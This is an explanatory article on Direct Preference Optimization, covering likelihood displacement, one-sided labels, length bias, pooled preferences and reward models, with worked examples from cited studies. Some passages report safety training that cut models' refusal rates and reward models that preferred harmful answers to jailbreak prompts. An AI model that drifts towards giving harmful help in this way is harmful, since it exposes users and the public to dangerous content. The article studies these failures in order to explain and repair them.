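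### Preferred answers that lose probability

A training log usually records the loss, the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected answers, the margin between those rewards, and the accuracy (the share of pairs with a positive margin). According to *Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?* (2024), a positive margin means that the policy distinguishes the two answers better than the reference model did. The margin can be positive even when the preferred answer has not become more likely.

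The loss can fall sharply even as the model becomes less likely to give the preferred answer. Suppose the reference model gives each answer in a pair a probability of 0.3, and training lowers the preferred answer to 0.2 and the rejected one to 0.02. With β = 0.5, the loss drops from 0.693 to 0.275. But the two answers have lost 0.38 of probability between them, all of it to answers that nobody rated. Those answers now make up 78% of what the model produces, up from 40%.

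The loss and the margin can't reveal this. The warning sign is that the implicit reward of the preferred answers, −0.20 in the example, keeps falling while the margin grows. The fall can begin even after a good start. In a toy model that Yan and colleagues built, with four prompts and ten possible answers, the preferred answers gained probability at first and lost it later, while the answers outside the data gained.

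Yan and colleagues attribute the fall in the preferred answer's probability to an imbalance in the loss. When the preferred answer has a probability of 0.2 and the rejected one 0.02, the loss is ten times as sensitive to a small change in the rejected answer's probability as to the same change in the preferred one's. But if the changes are measured in log-probabilities, the loss is equally sensitive to both, so the imbalance alone doesn't explain the fall.

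Answers share parameters, so training the model to make the rejected answer less likely can also make a similar preferred answer less likely. If answers did not share parameters, training on a pair would always make the preferred answer more likely.

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term *likelihood displacement* for the fall in the preferred answers' probability, and show that it can occur even with one prompt and one-word answers. They used DPO to train three small models to say whether they agreed with a statement, with a single prompt in each run. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 on average over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most.

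A language model represents each token by a vector, and tokens with related meanings tend to have similar vectors. Training on a pair of one-word answers moves the model's internal state in the direction found by subtracting the rejected word's vector from the preferred word's. If both words are refusals with similar meanings, the subtraction removes much of what they share, including the sense of refusal. The remaining direction may match the vector for "Yes" better than the vector for "No".

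Displacement is often harmless. When Llama-3-8B learned to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but variants such as a lower-case "yes" took its place. Razin and colleagues point out that DPO has improved many general-purpose models, so much of the displacement in ordinary training is probably of this kind. A falling implicit reward is therefore a reason to read some sampled answers, not proof that the run has failed.

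Their experiment on safety training is an example of the harmful kind. They tried to make two models refuse unsafe requests more often. Each model wrote two answers to every request, and a judge model marked refusals as preferred. Both models already refused most of the time, so for over 70% of the requests both answers were refusals, and in those cases a reward model chose the preferred one. After DPO, the refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. The training aimed only at refusal, so a trade-off with helpfulness can't explain the drop.

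These pairs came from the models themselves, the source that did best in the mathematics experiment. The results may have differed because Yan and colleagues took the best and worst of eight answers and discarded prompts where all the answers were equally good or bad, whereas Razin and colleagues compared two answers whatever their quality. A model's own answers help only if they differ in the respect the developer cares about. In a control run that supports this explanation, Razin and colleagues trained on human-labelled answers from a range of other models, and the preferred answers gained probability and the models kept refusing.

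The repair is to remove pairs that are too similar from the model's point of view. Razin and colleagues measure this with the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. As a model reads an answer, it computes an internal vector at each token. Adding these up gives one vector for the preferred answer, H_w, and one for the rejected answer, H_l. The score is

CHES = H_w · H_l − H_w · H_w

where the dot is the inner product, which is large when two vectors are long and point the same way. A higher score means more similar answers. Computing it takes one pass over the data without training. On a general dataset, subsets with higher scores produced more displacement in every model tested, whereas counting the edits needed to turn one answer into the other predicted almost nothing.

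For the refusal data, Razin and colleagues used a version of the score that corrects for length and kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores. DPO then raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. Adding a supervised fine-tuning term to the loss also prevented the drop, but raised refusals less. Filtering discards most of the data, though. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but refusal rates fell again when they kept more.

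### Labels that all point one way

In the last section's example, raters preferred one answer 73.1% of the time, and training stopped where the opposing labels balanced. If one answer always wins, there are no opposing labels, so no margin is large enough to end training. Under the Bradley-Terry model, σ of the reward difference must then equal 1, which happens only when the difference is infinite. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) point out in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that the best policy then gives the losing answer a probability of zero, whatever the value of β.

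This matters in practice because small samples often produce one-sided preferences. If 80% of people prefer an answer, there is a 51% chance that three raters will all choose it. With one label per pair, every pair looks unanimous. *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* (2024) makes the related criticism that DPO-style methods treat each label as certain, even though human judgements vary.

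RLHF is less exposed to this, according to Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, because developers usually regularise the reward model so that its scores stay finite. In DPO, the regularisation has to come from something else, such as a small learning rate, a single pass through the data or early stopping. Conflicting labels on similar prompts probably help too, since the model uses the same parameters for all of them.

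When a run overfits, the margin on the training pairs keeps rising and the loss approaches zero, while accuracy on held-out pairs stays flat or falls. A developer who looks only at the training pairs will think the run is still improving.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' repair is identity preference optimisation (IPO), which replaces the logistic loss with a squared distance from a fixed target. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, gives the loss for a pair, which up to a constant factor is

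( log( π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − log( π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) − 1/(2β) )²

With β = 0.5 the target gap is 1, which means multiplying the odds of the preferred answer against the rejected one by e, or about 2.7. With β = 0.1 the factor is e⁵, or about 148. Going past the target increases the loss, so β still limits how far the policy moves even when all the labels agree. If there are only two answers and 73.1% of the labels favour one of them, the opposing targets partly cancel, and at β = 0.5 the loss is lowest at a gap of 0.46 instead of 1.

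The argument that DPO's margin has no limit is mathematical, but there is less evidence that IPO works better. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested IPO on small artificial problems with a few possible answers. On Yan and colleagues' mathematics tests, IPO did worse than their modified DPO, which uses a smaller β for rejected answers. IPO limits the gap between two log-ratios, but because it depends only on their difference, the probabilities of both answers can still fall. Razin and colleagues found likelihood displacement with IPO as well.

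In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) train several policies on separate parts of the data and combine them, favouring answers on which the policies agree. An answer that one policy favours because of a few unlucky labels then gains little. This requires training several models instead of one.

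### Answers that grow longer

Preferred answers are often longer than rejected ones. AI judges tend to favour longer answers, and large models write more than small ones, so both of Olmo 3's data sources had this bias. The preferred answer was at least 538 tokens longer in a fifth of the judged pairs, and at least 564 tokens longer in a fifth of the Qwen pairs. A model trained on such pairs becomes more long-winded.

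The standard log doesn't show whether answers are getting longer, because the model never generates any during DPO training. The developer has to pause training at intervals, have the model answer a fixed set of prompts, and compare the average length of its answers with that of the reference model's. If length rises much faster than quality, the training is probably rewarding length itself.

To counter the bias, Ettinger and colleagues filtered the chat and multi-turn parts of the Instruct data, keeping only pairs whose answers differed in length by no more than 100 tokens. Their loss already divided by length, but that alone was evidently not enough. They did not apply this limit to the Think pairs, since longer answers help with reasoning.

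The filter made answers much shorter and lowered scores on mathematics benchmarks after DPO. The team accepted the lower scores because they almost always preferred the shorter answers when they read the outputs. They tried several limits and chose one partly by reading samples, so the length of Olmo 3 Instruct's answers reflects the taste of a few developers. The loss in mathematics was temporary. Reinforcement learning was more stable when it started from the concise model, and it ended with higher scores, possibly because the 7B model had only 8,000 tokens per answer in that stage and concise reasoning made better use of them.

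## Why the finished model gives its users little control

In the abstract of the DPO paper, Rafailov and colleagues report that the method gives better "ability to control sentiment of generations" than PPO, but this control belongs to the developer. For their film-review experiment, they trained a separate DPO model at each of four values of β, from 0.05 to 5. Someone with all the models could pick a more or less cheerful one, but a user given only one would have no setting to adjust.

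### How to test for control

Suppose an assistant has a slider for brevity. At a minimum, moving it towards "brief" should make answers shorter. It also matters how short and how long the answers can get, whether equal movements have roughly equal effects, and what else changes. A slider whose five positions give answers of 400, 395, 390, 385 and 100 words always moves in the right direction and has a wide range, but nobody can use it to get 250 words. If the 100-word answers also leave out safety warnings, users who choose brevity lose something they didn't agree to give up.

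*Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (De las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues, 2026) measures this kind of control in agents that play computer games. The study didn't cover DPO or language models, so it shows how to test for control but not how much control a DPO model offers. The agents were trained with a version of PPO and receive preference weights as part of their input. In Tetris, for example, the weights set the importance of clearing several lines together, dropping pieces quickly and rotating pieces.

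The team trained 30 agents for each game, kept the best, and ran it with 30 evenly spaced sets of preference weights. For each criterion, they then calculated Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how closely the ranking of the settings by preference weight matches their ranking by result. A value of 1 means a higher weight always brought a better result on that criterion, 0 means there was no consistent relationship, and −1 means a higher weight always brought a worse result.

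| Game | Rank correlation for each criterion |
|---|---|
| Tetris | combos 0.87, drops 0.73, rotations 0.70 |
| Snake | death 0.96, food −0.16, corpses −0.66 |
| MOBA (a team battle game) | experience 0.74, death 0.52, towers 0.06 |

All three controls worked in Tetris. When the team switched the preference weights to rotation alone mid-game, the agent soon began turning pieces much more often. In Snake, however, raising the weight on corpses lowered the agent's result for corpses, possibly because of a badly designed reward. Some other controls had no further effect beyond a certain point.

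The usual scores in this field don't detect such failures. The most common one, hypervolume, measures how large a region of possible outcomes a set of solutions beats. In the MOBA game, an ordinary PPO agent that took no preference weights as input scored 1.33 on hypervolume, while the controllable agent scored 0.37, because the ordinary agent was better at the game. A language model's average benchmark score doesn't detect these failures either, since a model can answer very well and still ignore requests to answer differently.

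Rank correlation also misses some faults, because it uses only the order of the results. The brevity slider that jumps from 385 words to 100 would get a perfect score. Testing a slider's range and whether its steps are even requires looking at the results themselves, and testing for side effects requires measuring the qualities that the user did not ask to change.

### The argument in four premises

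An ordinary DPO model has no slider to test. The argument that this is due to the method itself, rather than to developers neglecting to add a slider, depends on four premises.

1. The loss has no input for who is asking. For each pair, it uses a prompt and two answers.
2. Developers pool labels from different people, and often labels for different criteria, without telling the model which is which.
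3. Whatever the model learns from the labels is stored only in the policy's parameters, so there is no separate score to edit.
4. β and the reference model are fixed during training, and the strength of the finished model is fixed with them.

If these premises always held, users would receive a single compromise and could not ask for a different one, separate it into its parts or weaken it. Each premise is partly true, but only the one about pooling gives the argument most of the support it needs.

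### Who is asking

The formula has no separate input for the user, but the prompt can include any information about them. A developer could add "the reader is twelve years old" to some of the training prompts and collect labels that suit a twelve-year-old. DPO would then train the model to respond to that sentence, with no change to the loss. The training data needed for this is usually missing, though. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) points out that information about the user often exists when people use the model, because assistants with user accounts already see custom instructions, settings and stored memories.

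Users also have some control over a model whose preference data contained no examples of steering. For example, if they ask for a shorter answer, they usually get one.

But a prompt does badly on the stricter parts of the test. "A little shorter" has no fixed meaning, and firmer wording does not shorten the answer proportionally. Preference training can also weaken a prompt's effect. If raters always chose the more thorough answer, even when the prompt asked for brevity, DPO would train the model to give such requests less weight. At least one experiment has found that DPO weakened a control the model already had.

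Steering by prompt also requires users to know what to ask for. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine an assistant that helps school students apply to college. Most of the students who rate its answers come from richer families and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for poorer students. Training on their ratings makes the assistant mention the grant less. Students can still ask about it, but those who most need the information may not know the grant exists.

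One response is to have the system work out what the user wants. Wang, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *A-IPO*, criticise DPO for assuming a single scoring function suits everybody. Their method adds a module that breaks the prompt into smaller questions, retrieves relevant facts from Wikipedia and predicts the user's intention. The reward includes a bonus for answers that resemble the predicted intention. On a benchmark the team built, this raised the win rate by up to 24.8 percentage points.

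Better guesses about intention are useful, but they don't give the user control. The module predicts intention from the prompt, so two people who type the same words get the same prediction, however different their tastes. If the guess is wrong, the user has to go back to rewording the prompt.

### Half for brief, half for detailed

In the earlier three-answer example, the reference model gave the brief answer A a probability of 0.5 and the detailed answer B a probability of 0.3. Suppose that half the raters always choose A, half always choose B, and nobody records who chose which. The two sets of labels balance, so the fitted rewards for A and B are equal and the policy keeps the reference model's odds of 5 to 3 for A over B.

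Leaving aside the off-topic answer C, people who want brevity get it 62.5% of the time, and people who want detail get it 37.5% of the time. Each group's labels were perfectly consistent, but training on them didn't change these percentages. A different β wouldn't help, because zero reward difference divided by β is still zero.

No other single policy would do better on average. Brodkey and colleagues describe the same situation with two equally common types of user, who each get a utility of 1 from their favourite answer and 0 from the other one. Any fixed mixture of the two answers has an average utility of 1/2. A policy that is given each user's type can give everyone their favourite, for an average of 1.

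With an uneven split, β strongly affects how often the policy gives each answer. If 60% of raters always choose B, the fitted reward difference is log(0.6/0.4), or 0.405. At β = 0.5, the policy gives B 57% of the time, close to the raters' own split. At β = 0.1, it gives B 97% of the time, so the 40% who want a brief answer almost never get one. Wang and colleagues say that DPO often defaults to majority views, which fairly describes the policy at β = 0.1 but not the one at β = 0.5.

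Pooling different criteria has the same effect as pooling different people. Siththaranjan and colleagues define *hidden context* as anything that influences a label but is missing from the model's input, including who the rater is and which criterion they apply. Their test case was Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, which Rafailov and colleagues had also used. Raters judged helpfulness in one part of the data and harmlessness in the other.

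The team trained one reward model on each part and one on both together. They then gave the models pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick an assistant into giving harmful help. Each pair contained a safe answer and a harmful one.

| Training labels | Prefers the harmful answer | Picks the more helpful answer to ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
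| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, pooled | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The pooled model's scores lie between those of the other two, at a point nobody chose. All three are reward models, but DPO fits its implicit reward to labels with the same loss, so the policy would contain the same compromise. In this dataset, the developer knows which criterion each label belongs to and could keep the two parts separate. When one rater puts accuracy first and another puts friendliness first, and neither says so, the developer has no record of which criterion decided each label.

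### What anonymous labels cannot reveal

When raters disagree, DPO's implicit reward ranks answers by *Borda count*, a rule from voting theory. An answer's Borda count is the chance that a random rater prefers it to another answer drawn at random from the data. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this result for a reward model trained on pooled labels, and *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) extends the proof to DPO. The proof uses the fact that, at the best fit, the predicted share of comparisons each answer wins equals the actual share, so an answer that wins a larger share needs a higher reward.

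Borda count gives little weight to how strongly people prefer one answer to another. In one of Shirali and colleagues' examples, 90% of users slightly prefer the second of two answers, with a reward of 1 for the second and 0.5 for the first. The other 10% find the second answer offensive, with a reward of −10 for the second and 0.5 for the first. The first answer has the higher average reward, 0.5 against −0.1, but the second wins 56% of the comparisons, so DPO gives the second the higher implicit reward.

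More labels of the same kind would not correct this. If everyone in another population preferred the second answer by a reward difference of 0.24, it would also win 56% of comparisons. The second answer is the worse choice for the first population, but both populations produce the same data, so no method can distinguish them using only anonymous choices. Shirali and colleagues prove more generally that, for any continuous model of how people choose, nobody can reliably learn which answers have the highest average reward without information about the raters.

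Borda count can also favour an answer that few people strongly prefer. Shirali and colleagues imagine three equally common types of reader. One strongly prefers long summaries, one strongly prefers short ones, and one slightly prefers medium ones. Long and short summaries both have an average reward of 1.33 and medium ones have 1, but DPO ranks medium first. In this example, medium wins only 50.3% of its comparisons with either of the others, so DPO would leave the reference model's probabilities almost unchanged, as it did when raters split evenly between A and B.

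The ranking also depends on how often each answer appears in the data. In another example, two types of user disagree about two answers, and both types give a third answer a reward of 4. Raising the third answer's share of the data from 2% to 4% reverses DPO's ranking of the other two, even with unlimited labels. Gopalan and colleagues found a failure that also depended on how often each pair appeared, but it came from a policy with too few parameters. When raters disagree, the reversal can happen however flexible the policy is.

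Shirali and colleagues used 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys to test how common such reversals might be. They estimated how much people of different political leanings liked each option, then calculated Borda counts with different mixes of options in the comparisons. Changing the mix could alter the ranking for 306 questions (about 20%) and the top choice for 136 (about 9%). They did not train a language model for this test, and survey options differ from chatbot answers. The result suggests that the problem is real but affects a minority of questions.

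Pooling doesn't always distort the ranking. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the ranking matches the average if people's departures from the average are random, independent and equally spread for every answer. Disagreement over whether "start" or "begin" sounds better may come close to meeting these conditions, but disagreement over offensive jokes doesn't, because it is concentrated on particular answers.

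Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how bad the worst case can get. Their measure, distortion, divides the best average utility that any permitted policy could achieve by the average utility of the trained policy, so 1 is perfect. The answer depends on how consistently raters choose, which the formula expresses as a number s. With utilities between 0 and 1, a rater picks the best possible answer over the worst 73.1% of the time when s = 1 and 99.3% of the time when s = 5. If each rater labels one pair, every training method has a worst-case distortion of at least

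(s/2) × (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s))

This is 1.08 when s = 1 and 2.53 when s = 5. The worst case gets worse as raters become more consistent, because a rater who nearly always picks the better answer doesn't show how much better it is.

For highly consistent raters, DPO's worst case is at least about twice this minimum, and it can grow exponentially with s when the policy must stay close to the reference model. RLHF is equivalent to DPO in this analysis, so the problem comes from fitting a single reward to everyone's labels, whether or not the reward model is a separate network. Nash learning from human feedback, which seeks a policy that no other permitted policy beats on average in pairwise comparisons, comes close to the minimum for large s. These figures are for the least favourable populations, and ordinary users may lose much less.

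### Repairs, and what they leave fixed

Because anonymous choices are the obstacle, the fixes require collecting more information. Shirali and colleagues correct the DPO loss using pairs of labels known to come from the same person, which reveal how much people differ. They also consider having every type of user label every pair of responses. A modified DPO loss can then find the right policy, but it uses only the pairs on which all the types agree. They prove that, with more than three types, any loss that trains the policy directly, as DPO's does, must exclude the disagreements to find the right policy reliably.

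A test of the modified loss used Llama-3-8B and labels from three invented types of user, who preferred long, short or medium-length text. After ordinary DPO on anonymous labels, the implicit reward agreed with the average reward on 67.4% of test pairs. Training on unanimous labels raised this to 71.7%, a modest gain that required much more demanding data collection.

The time people take to choose may be an easier source of information to collect. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) treats a decision as evidence that builds up to a boundary, and does so faster when the preference is stronger. Response times can then be combined with anonymous choices to estimate the average strength of preference. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes a proposal by Chidambaram and colleagues to collect richer feedback, such as three-way comparisons,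 so that training can infer hidden types of rater and produce a separate policy for each.

Most of these methods aim at a better compromise, but they still give every user the same one. For the three types of reader, for instance, the policy with the highest average reward would give long and short summaries equally often, so people who love short summaries would get long ones just as often. Shirali and colleagues accept this limit and say a single policy makes sense when the system can't tell users apart, or when a shared standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste. They also regard how much each person's preferences should count as a social and political question that no training method can settle.

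Brodkey and colleagues avoid the single compromise by training one policy that takes a user's groups as input. The groups can overlap, and the method needs only one comparison from each person. In a test with people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning, which gave everyone the same mixture. The system needs each user's groups in training and in use, and enough people from each group. It adapts to groups rather than individuals, so someone whose taste differs from their group's is no better off unless the assistant lets them choose another group.

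### Reading the reward back out

DPO doesn't produce a separate reward model, but anyone who has both the policy and the reference model can compute the implicit reward of any answer. That score can rank new answers or help to find labels that look wrong, but it can't restore distinctions that were lost before training. If half the raters wanted brief answers and half wanted detailed ones, the two kinds of answer get equal implicit rewards, just as they would if the raters had no preference. Nor can a score that mixes helpfulness and harmlessness be separated into two scores. To change the balance, a user would need a separate score for at least one of the criteria, from another model or from new labels.

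The remaining premise, that strength is fixed, is the weakest of the four. Training used one β, but the policy and the reference model together are enough to work out what another β would have produced. In the three-answer example, the ideal policy for β = 0.5 gives B a probability of 0.760. We can raise each answer's ratio of policy to reference probability to the power 0.5/2, multiply by its reference probability, and rescale the results to sum to one. This gives 0.419, 0.414 and 0.167, which is exactly the ideal policy for β = 2.

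A real model has too many possible answers to list, so practical methods approximate this calculation, for example while the model is choosing each token. The calculation also assumes that training reached its optimum, but a single pass with a small learning rate may stop earlier. In that case, a user can still strengthen or weaken the model's behaviour, but setting β = 2 won't exactly match the result of training with β = 2.

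### How much of the claim survives

Users of a DPO-trained model have some control, because they can write prompts and, with access to the right models, change how strongly the preference training affects the output. But ordinary DPO gives them no setting with a known effect on the balance between criteria, and they can't derive one from the finished model alone if training pooled the labels.

How much this matters depends on the user. Anyone with an open model and its published reference model can adjust the strength and compute the implicit reward. Chat users of the same model can usually change only the prompt, because they can't see either model's probabilities. Even full access would do little for the charity that wants answers for nine-year-olds, because the labels don't record whether an answer suits that age.

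Little of this is specific to DPO's loss. Training a reward model on the same anonymous pairs would also mix the criteria, and whether keeping that model gives users more control is a separate question. The developer's most important decision, made before either method starts, is whether to record who gave each label and which criterion it was for. Later training can use this information if it was recorded, but can't recover it from the choices alone.

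## What keeping a separate reward model would change

RLHF also produces a policy in which the strength and balance of preferences are fixed. Someone who receives only the policy gains no control from the reward model used to train it.

If the developer keeps the reward model, other people can use it too. It can score any answer to any prompt, whoever wrote the answer, and it still works after the policy's training has ended.

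### Reusing a reward model

A separate reward model can score new answers to prompts that nobody has labelled. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, tested this on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Their starting model, Tülu 2 13B, solved 46% of the test problems after supervised fine-tuning. Running PPO on the benchmark's training problems, with a 70-billion-parameter reward model scoring the answers, raised this to 62%. DPO would first have needed labelled pairs of answers to those training problems. The reward model has to be good enough, though. One with 13 billion parameters, trained on a general dataset called UltraFeedback, gave worse results with mathematics prompts than with UltraFeedback prompts.

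A reward model can also steer an answer while the policy is writing it, by scoring several possible continuations and favouring the better ones.

Reward models for different criteria can work together. In multi-objective RLHF, the developer trains one reward model per criterion, and reinforcement learning maximises their weighted sum:

r(x, y) = w₁ r₁(x, y) + w₂ r₂(x, y) + …

Here w₁, w₂ and so on are the preference weights. Changing the balance requires another run of reinforcement learning but no new labels. Adding a criterion requires labels and a reward model for that criterion only, and the existing reward models stay as they are. The weights or scores must be adjusted when the reward models use different scales. If helpfulness scores range from −10 to 10 and harmlessness scores from −1 to 1, the combined reward depends almost entirely on helpfulness even when the preference weights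 are equal.

*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) combined two sources of reward in one training run. A program checked answers to mathematics problems, and a reward model scored answers to chat prompts. Training on both gave better average results than training on either alone. However, each answer received only one kind of score, so the experiment doesn't show how well a policy can balance two criteria within the same answer.

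Changing the balance this way requires a separate reward model for each criterion, because a reward model trained on pooled labels mixes the criteria just as DPO does.

### Picking the best of several answers

In best-of-n sampling, the policy generates n answers to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. This doesn't change the policy itself.

In the earlier three-answer example, the reference model gives the detailed answer B 30% of the time, and B has the highest reward. Suppose the reference model writes four answers and the user gets the one with the highest reward. There is a 24% chance (0.7⁴) that none of the four is B, so the user gets B 76% of the time. DPO would ideally reach the same figure at β = 0.5. The number of samples therefore controls how strongly the reward affects the output. With two samples the user gets B 51% of the time,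 and with eight, 94%. Every number of samples matches some β in this example because the rewards take only two values. With more varied rewards, the match is only approximate.

Separate reward models let the user change the balance too. Suppose the policy has written four answers to the question about painkiller doses. The pharmacist puts a preference weight of 0.75 on helpfulness and 0.25 on harmlessness, and the parent does the reverse. The charity that writes for nine-year-olds has added a reward model for reading level and weights all three criteria equally.

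| Answer | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Reading level | Pharmacist's total | Parent's total | Charity's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | **2.25** | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.25 | **1.75** | 1.33 |
| 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 3 | 1.88 | 1.63 | **2.17** |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

All three get different answers from the same policy and the same four samples. Best-of-n doesn't use the policy's probabilities, so it also works with a chat service that returns only text, as long as the user can run the reward models.

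But best-of-n can only choose among answers the policy already produces, and it can make any one answer at most n times as likely. If the policy produces something a nine-year-old can follow once in 1,000 attempts, a set of 16 samples contains such an answer only 1.6% of the time. The charity would do better to ask for answers a nine-year-old can follow in the prompt, then use best-of-n to pick the most readable one.

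The gain also depends on the reward model. Ivison and colleagues had Tülu 2 13B, before any preference training, write 16 answers to each question, then used a reward model to choose one. On benchmarks that require a written answer, choosing with a 13-billion-parameter reward model raised the average score by 5.8 points. A 70-billion-parameter reward model, trained on the same data and choosing from the same answers, raised it by 10.3 points.

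### What each kind of change requires

The table assumes that the RLHF and best-of-n columns have one reward model per criterion.

| Change | Plain DPO | RLHF | Best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength | Train again on the same pairs with a new β | Repeat reinforcement learning with a new β | Change n |
| Balance | Relabel the pairs or change the mixture, then train again | Change the preference weights and repeat reinforcement learning | Change the preference weights |
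| New criterion | Collect pairs that reflect the criterion, then train again | Collect pairs, train one more reward model and repeat reinforcement learning | Collect pairs and train one more reward model |

With best-of-n, a user can change the strength and balance of the preferences from one question to the next. With RLHF, keeping the reward model mainly saves the developer from collecting labels again, and the user has nothing to adjust.

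A developer using DPO can also avoid collecting those labels by keeping a reward model for each criterion. To change the balance between criteria, the developer reweights the models' scores, uses them to relabel the existing answers automatically, and runs DPO on the new pairs. So the advantage in the RLHF column comes from having these reward models and doesn't depend on PPO.

### Using the DPO model as the reward model

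The DPO paper's subtitle, *Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model*, suggests that a separate reward model is unnecessary. The implicit reward still mixes the criteria, but it might be good enough for changing strength with best-of-n or for scoring answers to new prompts. It is useful only if it ranks answers well, including answers unlike those in the training data.

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) compared DPO's implicit reward model with a separate reward model in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. They used three models, with 2 to 7 billion parameters, and three preference datasets. For each combination, they trained a separate reward model and a DPO model on the same pairs, then measured how often each gave the preferred answer the higher score. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The table shows the results after training on Anthropic's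 Helpful and Harmless dataset.

| Model | Same dataset: separate | Same dataset: implicit | Five other datasets: separate | Five other datasets: implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 70.8% | 70.8% | 64.1% | 59.7% |
| Gemma-7B | 71.7% | 75.3% | 68.3% | 66.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 72.3% | 70.7% | 68.1% | 63.2% |

Across all three training sets, DPO's implicit reward and the separate reward model did about equally well on held-out pairs from the same dataset. On other datasets, the separate reward model did better in over 90% of the comparisons, by about 3 percentage points on average. Both often lost more than that when moved to unfamiliar data, so a separate reward model reduces the loss but doesn't eliminate it.

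A gap of 3 points can still affect training. Lin and colleagues had a DPO-trained Gemma-2B write eight answers to each prompt in a new set, paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one, and ran DPO again. The starting model beat GPT-4 in 10.1% of comparisons. After two rounds, it won 13.9% when a separate reward model scored the answers and 11.1% when the implicit reward was used instead.

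Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* A separate reward model computes its score from an internal vector that represents the whole answer, and answers with similar meanings tend to have similar vectors. The implicit reward instead adds up changes in the log-probabilities of the answer's particular tokens. Words that could fill the same place in a sentence share a fixed total probability, so training that raises the score of one wording can lower the score of another with the same meaning.

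Their clearest test used prompts that ask whether a model agrees with a statement. They wrote four answers that agreed, which they marked as preferred, and four that disagreed. After training, both kinds of reward ranked these answers perfectly. They then reworded all eight answers without changing the meaning. Separate reward models still ranked every pair correctly, but implicit rewards ranked only about 2% correctly. This is far worse than guessing, and it fits the explanation that rewordings of a preferred answer lose reward while rewordings of a rejected answer gain it.

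The results are less one-sided with ordinary data. Razin and colleagues trained six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback and averaged their accuracy.

| Test pairs | Separate reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, held out | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| The same pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

The implicit reward was ten points better on mathematics and code, and the team left explaining why to future work. According to *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), DPO is simpler to train but generalises less well, but this result shows that how well it generalises depends on how the new data differs from the old. The studies also disagree about held-out pairs from the training dataset, where Lin's team found no consistent gap, so the settings probably matter too.

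Razin and colleagues show that the implicit reward can rank answers well even if the model hasn't learned to write good ones. This counts against another explanation some researchers had proposed for its poor ranking, that the same model must also learn to write good answers, which is harder than recognising them. To score every correct answer higher than every wrong one by a margin of δ, the policy needs to raise the probability of correct answers by a factor of at most exp(δ/β). With a margin of 1 and β = 0.5, a correct answer with a probability of one in a billion need only rise to about seven in a billion. They confirmed this with a puzzle that asks for a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. The implicit reward picked the valid route in 99.3% of test pairs, but the same model never wrote a valid route.

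The implicit reward is a reasonable way to rank answers that resemble the training data. It is riskier for best-of-n selection among answers in an unfamiliar style. A charity that asked for much simpler wording would run into this risk, because the implicit reward is most sensitive to wording.

### Which method trains the better policy

A developer might also prefer RLHF because it may produce better answers. In 2024, Ivison and colleagues compared PPO and DPO on five datasets, giving both methods the same labelled pairs. PPO had the higher average score on every dataset, but its overall lead was only 0.7 points. It scored 2.9 points higher than DPO in coding and 2.3 higher in safety, but 2.5 lower in truthfulness. (PPO is also ahead in their results table when the starting model is the newer Llama 3 8B, although they report the opposite in the accompanying text.) The choice of data mattered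 much more, with average scores after DPO ranging from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 datasets.

Later work suggests that much of the difference comes from how recently the policy wrote the answers it learns from. Lanchantin and colleagues varied this while training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In offline DPO, the starting model wrote all the answers. In online DPO, the current policy wrote new answers for every update. In semi-online DPO, a copy of the policy wrote the answers, and the copy was refreshed only every few updates. The team also trained the model with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that favours answers scoring above the average of a group written for the same prompt.

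| Training | MATH-500 accuracy | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4% | 27.3% |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 53.2% |
| Semi-online DPO, every 10 updates | 57.2% | 81.6% |
| Online DPO | 58.7% | 83.1% |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 75.2% |

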